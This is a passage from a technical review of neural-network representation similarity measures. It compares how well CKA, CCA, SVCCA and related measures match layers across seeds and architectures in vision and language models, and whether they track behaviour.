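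Kornblith and colleagues trained ten models, each from a different seed, to translate English into German. They tested only the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence. The encoder's 12 sublayers alternate between self-attention, which lets each token draw on the other tokens in the sentence, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token on its own. They ran 3,000 news sentences through the encoders and recorded one row of activations for each of the 75,804 tokens. They then ran the matching test on all 45 pairs of networks.

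Random guessing would find the right sublayer 8.3% of the time. A stricter baseline is 50%, the accuracy of a measure that always found the right depth but did not distinguish an attention sublayer from the feed-forward sublayer that follows it.

### Four places to read a sublayer

Each sublayer carries out four operations in order, and the researchers recorded the activations after each one:

1. **Layer norm.** For each token, subtract the average of its features and divide by their standard deviation.
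2. **Scale.** Multiply each feature by a learned number, which is the same for all tokens.
3. **Attention or feed-forward.** Carry out the sublayer's main computation.
4. **Residual.** Add the result to the sublayer's original input, and pass the sum on to the next sublayer.

The matching accuracy depends heavily on which of the four readings the researcher uses:

| Measure | Layer norm (%) | Scale (%) | Attention/feed-forward (%) | Residual (%) |
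|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
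| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

Only linear regression on the residual reading falls below 50%. The lowest of the other 39 accuracies is 70.5%.

### Is CKA better than SVCCA here?

Linear CKA clearly beats SVCCA at only one of the four positions tested, after the scale operation, where it leads SVCCA with the mean squared correlation by 8.7 percentage points. It trails that version by 6.8 points after layer norm, by 4.8 after the main computation and by 11.1 after the residual addition. SVCCA with the plain mean correlation, the version that Raghu and colleagues proposed, scores lower. Linear CKA leads it by 12.6 points after scaling, but is level with it after layer norm and slightly behind at the other two positions.

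If the researchers matched every network against each of the other nine, as in the convolutional test, each accuracy is based on 1,080 picks, and 11.1 points is about 120 picks. All the picks involve the same ten networks, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The claim that CKA is better than SVCCA at matching sublayers is therefore too broad. Kornblith and colleagues write in their main text that all the measures passed the test, and that RBF CKA and CCA with the mean squared correlation did slightly better than the rest. But in their abstract they contrast CKA with CCA without mentioning this exception, and they repeat the contrast in their conclusion. The evidence supports the narrower claim that CKA is far better at matching the layers of convolutional networks. For Transformer sublayers, the ranking depends on where the researcher reads the activations and on which kernel CKA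 uses.

CKA's accuracy depends heavily on the kernel. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 has the highest accuracy in the table at three of the four readings, and it beats both versions of SVCCA at every reading except the third. With a bandwidth of 0.2, it has the lowest accuracy at three readings and the fourth lowest at the other. On the residual reading, changing the bandwidth from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the accuracy by 22 points. No bandwidth is best at every reading, since 0.8 does better than 0.4 after the main computation.

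At all four readings, accuracy rises and then falls as the kernel narrows from linear through 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.2. Some emphasis on nearby tokens thus seems to help, but too much hurts. These results favor 0.4 or 0.8, but the evidence for choosing either width comes from the same table. The best RBF CKA result is therefore the best of three attempts, which matters when comparing it with SVCCA.

### Why CCA and SVCCA recover

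All the sublayers have the same number of features, so none has an advantage in this test because of its width. The original Transformer, whose encoder also has 12 sublayers, used 512 features per token in its base version and 1,024 in its large version. With 75,804 rows, two unrelated sublayers of those widths would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.007 or 0.014, respectively. The corresponding figure for the widest layers of the convolutional network was 0.33.

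Tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so the effective number of examples is lower than the number of rows. Even if each sentence counted only once, the chance score would be 0.17 or 0.34, and it would still be the same for every candidate sublayer.

The tables also suit CCA better because each token has its own row and each feature has a single column. CCA's improvement is consistent with the earlier suspicion that flattening the image grid caused part of its trouble with convolutional networks. But the two experiments also differ in architecture, task and data, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from equal widths and how much from having far more rows than columns.

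### What truncation throws away

SVCCA is 0.9 to 15 points less accurate than plain CCA in every measurement, whichever way the correlations are averaged. The small principal components that SVCCA discards apparently help to identify the sublayer in these encoders. On the convolutional networks, discarding them had slightly raised accuracy.

The residual additions may explain this, since the sums after two neighbouring sublayers can share their largest components and differ mainly in small ones. Kornblith and colleagues found a related pattern in a 62-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections, where the activations after each addition resembled one another under linear CKA but those inside the blocks did not.

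The earlier example with variances of 100 and 1 shows what this would do to each measure. Suppose that the right sublayer shares both components with the sublayer we want to match, and that its neighbour shares only the large one. The scores are then:

| Measure | Right sublayer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.9999 |

CCA separates the two candidates easily, SVCCA cannot separate them at all, and linear CKA separates them by so little that a slight difference between seeds in the large component could reverse their order. Real sublayers have many more components and less extreme variances, but the example agrees with the residual column, where CCA with the mean squared correlation reaches 95.2%, SVCCA 84.7% and linear CKA 73.6%.

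RBF CKA reaches 98.1% on the same activations, so the difficulty does not come from comparing tables of similarities between inputs. Two tokens with nearly equal positions along the large components differ mostly along the small ones, so small components can also affect which tokens are close neighbours. This may be why a moderately narrow bandwidth helps so much on the residual reading.

Normalising each token also changes the results. Each sublayer begins by normalising the sum it receives, so the layer norm readings of sublayers 2 to 12 are normalised versions of the residual readings of sublayers 1 to 11. Yet linear regression scores 78.1% on the normalised activations and only 36.9% on the unnormalised ones. CCA with the mean squared correlation does the opposite, rising from 87.8% on the normalised activations to 95.2% on the unnormalised ones. CCA ignores linear changes to the features,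 but layer norm is not a linear change, because it rescales each token by a different amount. Without layer norm, tokens with large activations account for more of the variance. That might be enough to lower regression's accuracy, though Kornblith and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

### The checkerboard that only CKA detects

Kornblith and colleagues drew heat maps of the similarity between all 12 sublayers of one network and all 12 of another. After the main computation (attention or feed-forward), attention sublayers are more similar to other attention sublayers than to feed-forward ones, and feed-forward sublayers likewise resemble each other. Because the two kinds alternate, the map looks like a checkerboard. Of the measures compared, only CKA also shows this pattern one step earlier, after the scale operation and before the main computation.

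The pattern must come from the learned scales, since the two kinds of sublayer tend to amplify different features of their input. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose all sublayers receive the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance. Attention sublayers multiply the first feature by 3, and feed-forward sublayers multiply the second by 3, which gives variances of 9 and 1 in one kind and 1 and 9 in the other. Linear CKA between an attention and a feed-forward sublayer is then

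$$\frac{9\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 9}{9^2 + 1^2} = \frac{18}{82} \approx 0.22,$$

and the full table for four sublayers is a small checkerboard:

| | Attention 1 | Feed-forward 1 | Attention 2 | Feed-forward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Feed-forward 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Feed-forward 2 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |

CCA gives 1 in every cell because rescaling individual features doesn't change it. The accuracies confirm this, since both versions of CCA score the same before and after the scale operation. SVCCA's accuracy changes a little because rescaling can affect which components make up the 99% of variance it keeps.

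The scales probably also explain why linear CKA's accuracy rises from 78.6% to 95.6% at this step. A sublayer's immediate neighbours are always of the other kind, and they are the most likely wrong matches. The scales make the two kinds less alike, so a measure that responds to scale is less likely to match a sublayer to a neighbour.

Linear CKA clearly wins only at the reading after the scale operation, and that win depends on how the model divides its computation between scales and weights. Whether it counts in CKA's favour therefore depends on the earlier dispute about invariance. The weight matrices at the start of attention and the feed-forward network could absorb the learned scales without changing any translation. Every scale would then be 1, and the reading after the scale operation would be identical to the layer norm reading, apart from any constant that centring removes. Linear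 CKA's accuracy would drop back to 78.6%, SVCCA's would be 85.4%, and the checkerboard at this point would disappear.

Training produced this division consistently across ten seeds, which makes it useful for identifying a sublayer. It is weaker evidence that the matched sublayers serve the same function.

### Which kind of sublayer is more alike across networks?

Kornblith and colleagues report a single accuracy for all 12 sublayers together, so their table does not show whether attention or feed-forward sublayers are easier to match. Later studies have applied CKA to the two kinds separately. None of those described here includes SVCCA or counts correct matches, so they cannot show which measure is better, but they show how much the choice of sublayer matters.

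When networks differ only in seed, attention sublayers seem to vary more than feed-forward sublayers. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small Transformers on strings from an artificial grammar that resembles Python code. Across the 435 pairs of networks from 30 seeds, linear CKA averaged 0.26 for attention and 0.54 for feed-forward sublayers in two-layer models, and 0.25 and 0.47 in four-layer models. Training history also affected the attention scores. Two-layer models that first trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on one part of the grammar ended with an average of 0.30 for attention, compared with 0.25 for models that trained on the full grammar throughout. Their feed-forward average was slightly lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.54.

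A similar difference appears between vision Transformers with different training objectives. *Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2022) compared two models trained on images without labels. MoCo-V3 learns to recognise two crops of the same image as a pair, and MAE learns to fill in the missing parts of an image. CKA between the models was much lower for attention and normalisation layers than for fully connected layers, which belong to the feed-forward sublayers. The early and middle attention layers of MoCo-V3 did not resemble any attention layer of MAE. A matching test would still return a best match for those layers, but that match would mean very little.

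Shekhar and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objectives, but they used each model's published weights and did not compare several seeds of the same model. If attention layers in vision Transformers vary with the seed as much as those of Schulz and colleagues do, two copies of MAE trained from different seeds would show part of the difference too. The effect of fine-tuning on labelled images is harder to explain by seed alone. After fine-tuning, the attention and normalisation layers of the two models became the most similar, with a clear match between layers at the same depth. The fully connected layers became more similar in the early and middle parts of the network and less similar in the later part.

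The order can also reverse when the two networks share their starting weights. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good answers. CKA fell smoothly with depth for attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual sum, and was slightly lower for feed-forward outputs than for attention outputs. So feed-forward sublayers may change more than attention sublayers during further training, even if they agree better across seeds.

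In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed CKA between activations at 11 sites in the attention and feed-forward computations of each layer, rather than choosing one site. They used the scores to place each site on a single axis, averaged the positions within each layer, and compared base models with versions trained to reason. They paired layers by depth, which is reasonable because both versions start from the same weights. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one site, but it would also hide differences between sites like those between the columns in Kornblith and colleagues' table.

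Corresponding sublayers can be very similar and still be hard to match, because neighbouring sublayers may be just as similar. In *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) used CKA to compare sublayers within a single model. They compared outputs from before the residual addition, so the shared running sum could not account for any similarity. In a language model, an image classifier and a translation model, they found groups of feed-forward sublayers with very similar outputs. They found no such groups among attention sublayers.

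Feed-forward sublayers might therefore agree better across seeds and still be harder to match, since several candidates could have nearly the same score. An attention sublayer with a CKA of only 0.25 to its counterpart would be easy to match if every other sublayer scored 0.10. The average scores from Schulz and colleagues and the heat maps from Verma and colleagues each cover a different half of this comparison. To find out which kind is easier to match, a researcher would need to measure both halves in the same networks and count the correct picks for each kind.

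## Can the measures match layers of different architectures and language models?

CKA can match the layers of two different architectures in a sensible order, but SVCCA could not in the main direct comparison. Researchers can't check these matches the way they can for networks that differ only in random seed, because there are no known correct matches between different architectures. For example, the fourth layer of a 10-layer network might correspond to the fifth or sixth layer of a 14-layer network, to both, or to neither.

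Researchers therefore look for a bright diagonal in the heat map, and take it as evidence that the measure has found a real correspondence.

### What a diagonal is worth

A diagonal is unlikely to arise by accident. If ten layers were each matched at random to one of ten candidates, the matches would be in order, allowing repeats, about once in 108,000 tries. Real matches are less independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

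The bias from layer width can't explain a diagonal either. For unrelated layers, linear CKA's chance score is the product of one factor from each layer, so every layer of network A would score highest with the same layer of network B, producing a stripe. CCA's bias also produces stripes, because it raises scores most for the widest candidate layers.

A diagonal must therefore come from something the layers share, but they may not share much. Two image classifiers start from the same pictures and end with the same classes, so their first layers both stay close to the image and their last layers both separate the classes. If the representations change gradually in between, a diagonal could appear even if the two networks' intermediate steps differ. The highest possible linear CKA is also greater for layers that spread their variance similarly, so the diagonal could partly reflect a similar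 change in that spread with depth.

A missing diagonal is ambiguous in the same way as a low matching accuracy. Choosing the measure that gives the clearest diagonal would be circular if the aim is to find out whether the layers correspond in order. The tests on networks that differ only in seed give some independent evidence about which measure is more reliable.

### Convolutional networks of different designs

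Kornblith and colleagues used every measure in their study to compare the ten-layer network from their main test with ResNet-14, a residual network. They report that only CKA revealed a meaningful correspondence on the CIFAR-10 training images. They show the results as heat maps and give no numerical score, so readers have to judge the difference by eye.

The result agrees with CKA's success at matching copies of the same ten-layer network. However, that network's layers differ greatly in width, and CCA did worst under that condition. The comparison doesn't show how SVCCA would perform on two architectures whose layers all have the same width.

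Raghu and colleagues had earlier compared a convolutional network with a residual network. Their lower layers looked noticeably similar, but the similarity decreased in higher layers. The highest layers of the residual network were least similar to the lowest layers of the convolutional one. According to the figure's caption, the score is CCA similarity computed with the Fourier transform. There is no mention of truncation in the caption, so the score may not strictly be SVCCA.

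Kornblith and colleagues note that their SVCCA map resembles this figure. The fading similarity could reflect either the networks or a failure of the measure, as could the low SVCCA scores for middle layers across seeds. CKA's orderly map supports the view that the measure fails.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to compare networks of different depths, with and without residual connections, and found that the extra layers of a deeper network effectively fit between the layers of a shallower one.

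Corresponding layers can be at different relative depths in different architectures. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to compare vision Transformers with residual networks. The lower half of the residual network resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the Transformer, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The Transformer's highest layers did not closely resemble any part of the residual network.

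### Can a score identify the true architecture?

Researchers can check a comparison between architectures by testing which candidate network scores as most similar to a target whose architecture they already know. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran this test in *System Identification of Neural Systems* because neuroscientists use such scores to decide which artificial network best models the brain. They replaced the brain recordings with the target's activations and included the target's architecture among the candidates.

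The six architectures were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The matching candidate had a different seed from the target, except for MLP-Mixer, where it had identical weights. Han and colleagues showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 neurons from each target layer. They scored the candidates with linear CKA and ridge regression, but did not test SVCCA.

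CKA gave the highest score to the true architecture for every target tested. Some wrong candidates came close, even when the true one had identical weights, though the margins grew when the study used all the target's neurons. Regression misidentified several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, it sometimes matched ResNet18 to CORnet-S, which would wrongly suggest that the target had recurrent connections.

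To measure how clearly a score separates the right candidate from the others, Han and colleagues defined

$$\text{identifiability} = \frac{s_{\text{match}} - \bar{s}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{match}} + \bar{s}_{\text{other}}},$$

where $s_{\text{match}}$ is the score of the true architecture and $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ is the mean score of the rest. If the right network scores 0.80 and the others average 0.60, the index is 0.14. It was higher for deeper layers, and higher for natural images and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise.

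Han and colleagues attribute the second difference to the kind of image, but the number of images may also matter. They used only 135 images of texture and noise, but at least 3,000 in every other set. For two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 20, the chance score of linear CKA is about 0.13 with 135 images and 0.007 with 3,000. A higher chance score would bring the scores of the right and wrong candidates closer together.

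They also tested whether the scores could distinguish convolution from attention when the exact target architecture was not among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision Transformers with three target networks. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two groups on one layer of VGG13, seven layers of ResNet34 and seven layers of a large vision Transformer. Regression scores did not differ significantly on three, six and one layers, respectively. On other layers, the two groups' scores still often overlapped. A bright diagonal between a Transformer and a convolutional network is therefore poor evidence that their layers compute their results in the same way.

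### Language models at the same relative depth

The broadest study of layer matching across language models is Wolfram and Schein's *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), which compared 24 models from five companies, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activations at the end of every layer. Instead of using CKA or SVCCA, they scored two layers by the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that the layers have in common, a measure Gröger and colleagues also used. Unrelated layers would score about 0.005 by chance.

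In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of a text's ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had no neighbours in common, so the neighbours that the two models shared changed with depth.

Wolfram and Schein wanted to show that at least one property of the activations follows a consistent pattern across models. They do not claim that shared neighbours are the correct measure of similarity, and they mention several earlier studies whose measures showed no diagonal.

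They found that the most similar layers generally lie at proportional depths, so a layer 30% of the way through one model tends to match a layer about 30% of the way through another. However, the early layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B match those of the 32-layer Mistral-7B almost one to one, while many of Llama's middle layers correspond to just a few of Mistral's. The late layers all resemble one another, so their matches are less distinct.

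Wolfram and Schein tested for a diagonal pattern by comparing the mean score near the diagonal with the mean score elsewhere. Because neighbouring layers are not independent, Wolfram and Schein cut each map into overlapping 5-by-5 blocks and reassembled it at random 100,000 times, which preserves the similarity between neighbours but scrambles the overall pattern. The real difference was significant for every pair of models (p ≤ 0.005).

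However, the test is coarse for models of very different depths. If the deeper model has *n* layers and the shallower one has *m*, layer *i* of the deeper model counts as near the diagonal for layer *j* of the other when

$$j \le i \le j + n - m.$$

When one model has 80 layers and the other has 32, this band includes 49 of the 80 candidates for each layer of the 32-layer model, or 61% of the map. A significant result therefore shows only that early layers do not resemble late ones. The separate finding that the best matches lie at proportional depths is stronger evidence that each layer has a particular partner.

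The diagonal also depends on the inputs. When the texts were random strings of characters, the layers still shared many neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters, so they resembled each other across models, but the middle layers did not. The diagonal was only weak when one model received English texts and the other received their German translations. A claim that two layers correspond therefore has to specify the inputs.

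### Language-model studies that use CKA

CKA can also show a diagonal between language models, at least within one family. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compared Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems. The highest scores paired the models' layers almost in order, from shallow to deep. The study used CKA because it is a common measure, and did not compare it with SVCCA.

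*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 models from eight families, again using linear CKA. It gives a more specific reason for choosing CKA, that it suits models of different widths because it ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. SVCCA also ignores both, so this reason doesn't favour CKA. The study reports SVCCA as a check in an appendix.

One approach divides each model into two stages at the first layer where a simple classifier predicts better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct, then computes CKA separately for each stage. This requires no assumption about relative depth, but it cannot show which layers correspond within a stage.

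*NinaXander* (2026) joins language models from different architecture families without retraining them. Its main test of correspondence between layers is whether the joined models work, and it uses linear CKA and the fit of linear maps between layers only as additional indicators.

### SVCCA on learned features

SVCCA scores have shown strong similarities between language models of different sizes, but the comparison changed what the rows of the tables stand for. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's activation space and ideally stands for a single concept.

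The dictionaries of two models list their features in different orders, so Son and colleagues first paired features that were active on the same text. They repeatedly took the most correlated pair still available, until one dictionary had no features left. They then applied SVCCA to two tables of feature directions, one for each model, with paired features in matching rows. A high score means the features have similar geometric relations in both models.

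The highest score, 0.73, was between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Other pairs of middle layers scored between 0.64 and 0.71, and early layers scored about 0.35. Pairing features at random gave averages of at most 0.034, so even the low scores were far above chance. Allowing several features of one model to share a partner in the other lowered the highest score to 0.69 but left the pattern much the same.

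This supports a correspondence between the middle layers, but other scores from the same study point to different layers. The average correlation between paired features was highest for layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger, and also high for some early layers. Wolfram and Schein measured similarity by shared neighbours and found that it hardly varied with depth. These scores measure different things, so they can all be right, but none of them alone shows where two models are most alike.

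### The limits of taking the highest score

Picking the best match separately for each layer causes problems that a better similarity measure may not remove. Several layers of A can choose the same layer of B, others in B can remain unmatched, and the choices can run out of order. Consider an invented table of scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
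| A3 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Four matching rules give four different answers:

| Rule | A1 | A2 | A3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score for each layer | B2 | B1 | B2 | 2.14 |
| One-to-one | B2 | B1 | B3 | 2.12 |
| In order, sharing allowed | B1 | B1 | B2 | 2.10 |
| One-to-one and in order | B1 | B2 | B3 | 2.02 |

The one-to-one rule finds the highest total in which no two layers share a partner. The rule that keeps the order while allowing sharing can use a step-by-step calculation. If *S*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of A's layer *i* and B's layer *j*, the best total for the first *i* layers, ending at *j*, is

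$$F(i,j) = S(i,j) + \max_{k \le j} F(i-1,k).$$

For the first layer, *F*(1, *j*) is simply *S*(1, *j*).

The totals differ by at most 0.12, so small errors in the scores could matter less than the choice of rule. Imposing order also means that a diagonal is no longer evidence that the measure found corresponding layers. With three layers in each network, the last rule gives the diagonal whatever the scores are.

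Another option is to average the positions of several good matches. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) used this method on language models with an added memory module called Engram. It matched each layer of an Engram model to the average position of the five most similar layers in a baseline model under CKA, giving more weight to higher scores. Layer 5 of one Engram model aligned with about layer 12 of the baseline, which the paper interprets as a gain in effective depth.

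Averaging makes the result less sensitive to small differences in score, but it can distort positions. If a layer's best matches were layers 1 to 5 with nearly equal scores, the average would be about 3, even if layer 1 were the true match. If a layer resembled two distant groups of layers, the average could fall between them. The shift from 5 to 12 is too large to be explained by averaging over neighboring layers, but CKA alone cannot show that the two layers perform the same function.

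### Sharing a layer between several partners

Optimal transport allows a layer to have several partners while considering all the layers together. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, first find the cheapest way to match the neurons of each pair of layers. They then use those costs to match the layers. If *C* is the table of costs for networks with *L* and *M* layers, the matching *P* minimises

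$$\sum_{\ell,m} C_{\ell m}P_{\ell m}, \qquad \sum_m P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{L}, \quad \sum_\ell P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{M}, \quad P_{\ell m} \ge 0.$$

The constraints give every layer in a network equal weight. If the networks have the same depth, a one-to-one matching always achieves the lowest cost. With different depths, some layers have to divide their weight. Suppose A has two layers, B has three, and the cost is one minus these similarities:

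| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Matching each layer of A to its highest-scoring layer in B leaves B2 unmatched. Transport assigns two thirds of A1's weight to B1 and one third to B2, and it assigns one third of A2's weight to B2 and two thirds to B3.

Shah and Khosla applied the method to pairs of Llama and Qwen models and found that layers matched in order, although nothing in the method required it. They also found that one layer of a shallower model spread its weight over several consecutive layers of a deeper one. The method's constraints force a shallower model's layers to spread their weight, so the spreading is not itself evidence of a match, but the fact that the deeper model's layers are consecutive is. The constraints also force the method to match every layer, even one that has no real counterpart.

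As a check, they used each matching to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's on new texts, and calculated the correlation with the true activations:

| Models | Transport | Transport with layers shuffled | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
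| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

Transport does best for every pair, but its lead over the shuffled version is only 0.009 to 0.048. The shuffled version also beats the best single layer for four of the six pairs. Shah and Khosla expected it to do fairly well, since it still matches neurons as well as possible within each pair of layers. It also combines several layers, and averaging their predictions probably helps even when the layers are wrong. The reconstruction scores are therefore weak evidence that transport has found the right layers.

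Shah and Khosla found no orderly correspondence when they picked the best match for each layer separately, whether they compared layers by transport between neurons, linear prediction or distances between inputs. Wolfram and Schein also picked matches separately, but they used shared neighbours and found a clear order. The two studies used different texts and mostly different pairs of models, and Shah and Khosla averaged activations over all tokens instead of taking the last one. Any of these choices could affect whether layers match in order, so Shah and Khosla's result does not show that separate picks always fail.

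## Does success at matching layers show that a measure tracks behaviour?

A measure can find corresponding layers reliably and still miss changes that affect what a network does. The matching test checks only whether the measure picks the layer at the same position in the other network. Researchers who use similarity scores often want to know other things, such as whether two models will make the same mistakes or whether a layer has lost information that a task needs. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested measures against behaviour directly and found that CKA and PWCCA have opposite weaknesses.

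Two terms from statistics, specificity and sensitivity, can describe a similarity measure. A measure has specificity if its score barely changes when two representations differ in ways that don't matter, such as those caused by a different training seed. It has sensitivity if its score changes when the difference matters, for example because a layer has lost information that affects accuracy.

The matching test mainly measures specificity, because a measure can recognise the same layer in another network only if differences between seeds have little effect on its score. The score also has to vary with depth, since a measure that gave every pair the same score would do no better than chance. But the test doesn't involve damaging a layer to see whether the score drops, so finding more matches is mainly evidence that CKA is more specific, not more sensitive. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues,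 CKA is more specific than PWCCA but less sensitive.

They compared linear CKA, the orthogonal Procrustes distance and three versions of CCA without truncation, including PWCCA. They did not test SVCCA, so their CCA results can be applied to it only with caution.

### The orthogonal Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance did badly in Balogh and Jelasity's layer-matching tests, but it does well in these tests. Ding and colleagues rescale each centred matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1 before looking for the best rotation or reflection, which Balogh and Jelasity did not do. With this rescaling, the distance is $2 - 2\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*$, where $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $Y^{\top}X$. It is 0 if one layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and 2 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

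Ding and colleagues explain how it differs from the other measures by considering two layers with the same principal components but different singular values, $\sigma_X^i$ and $\sigma_Y^i$. The Procrustes distance is then

$$\sum_i \left(\sigma_X^i - \sigma_Y^i\right)^2,$$

so every component counts according to how much its extent differs between the layers. CCA ignores such differences, while CKA responds mostly to the largest components.

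### Is a new seed a bigger change than a new layer?

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues used BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons each. They took two copies with different seeds, A and B, and computed the distance from each layer of A to every layer of both copies. They repeated this for five pairs of models and averaged the results.

Under PWCCA, network A's seventh layer is further from network B's seventh layer than from any other layer of A. Changing the seed therefore changes the score more than moving from the middle of the network to either end. CKA distinguishes B's seventh layer from A's fourth and tenth layers, which are only three places away. The Procrustes distance distinguishes layers only when they are four or five places apart.

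This is a harder test than matching. The matching test compares A's seventh layer only with the layers of B, so a new seed can add a large amount to every distance without changing which layer is closest. That may be why PWCCA fails here but found the right sublayer 87% to 96% of the time in the Transformers that Kornblith and colleagues trained. The two results are compatible, though they come from different models and tasks.

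PWCCA's failure may also partly reflect real differences between the networks. Using distances between images, Mehrer and colleagues found that a late layer can resemble neighbouring layers more than its counterpart in another copy of the network, so a measure that gives the same result is not necessarily wrong.

### Deleting parts of a layer

For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer of BERT, smallest first, and compared what remained with the intact layer. They measured the damage with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With the last layer intact, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

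They counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance than a change of seed did under the same measure. For the last layer, the results were:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left, out of 768 | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

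By the time CKA detects the damage, the probe's accuracy has fallen by 17 percentage points from its original 30 above chance. Until then, the CKA distance from the original layer to the damaged one is no larger than the distance to a healthy copy trained from another seed. PWCCA detects the damage first, but only after the probe's accuracy has fallen by five points. It does so even though its large distances between seeds give it a high threshold.

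The order of the three measures follows from how they weight components. If the intact layer has component variances $\lambda_i$ and the components in the set *K* survive, the formulas for CKA and the rescaled Procrustes distance give

$$\operatorname{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in K}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_* = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in K}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}.$$

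CKA depends on the share of the squared variances that survives, and Procrustes on the share of the variance itself. PWCCA's weights grow roughly with the square root of the variance, and plain CCA counts all components equally. Suppose a layer has 100 components whose variances fall as 1/*i*, and only the ten largest survive. If a deleted direction counts as a correlation of 0, the similarities to the intact layer are:

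| Measure | Similarity after deleting 90 of 100 components |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.97 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes ($\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*$) | 0.75 |
| PWCCA | about 0.27 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 0.10 |

SVCCA would not detect the deletion under its usual definition, which averages over the directions of the smaller layer. Every direction that survives has an exact counterpart in the intact layer, so all the correlations equal 1 however many components are missing. CCA detects the deletion only if it divides by the width of the intact layer rather than the reduced one. This argument applies when researchers compare a layer with a reduced version of itself. If the other layer came from a different network, deleting components could change the SVCCA score.

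### Ranking measures by behaviour

These two tests assume that a new seed is unimportant and that a lost component matters. Ding and colleagues replaced the assumptions with a benchmark that measures what each representation can do:

1. Collect representations that differ in some way, such as depth, seed or number of deleted components.
2. Measure a behaviour *f* for each one, such as the accuracy of a probe.
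3. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, *A*.
4. For every other representation *B*, compute the difference in behaviour, $|f(A)-f(B)|$, and the distance, $d(A,B)$.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

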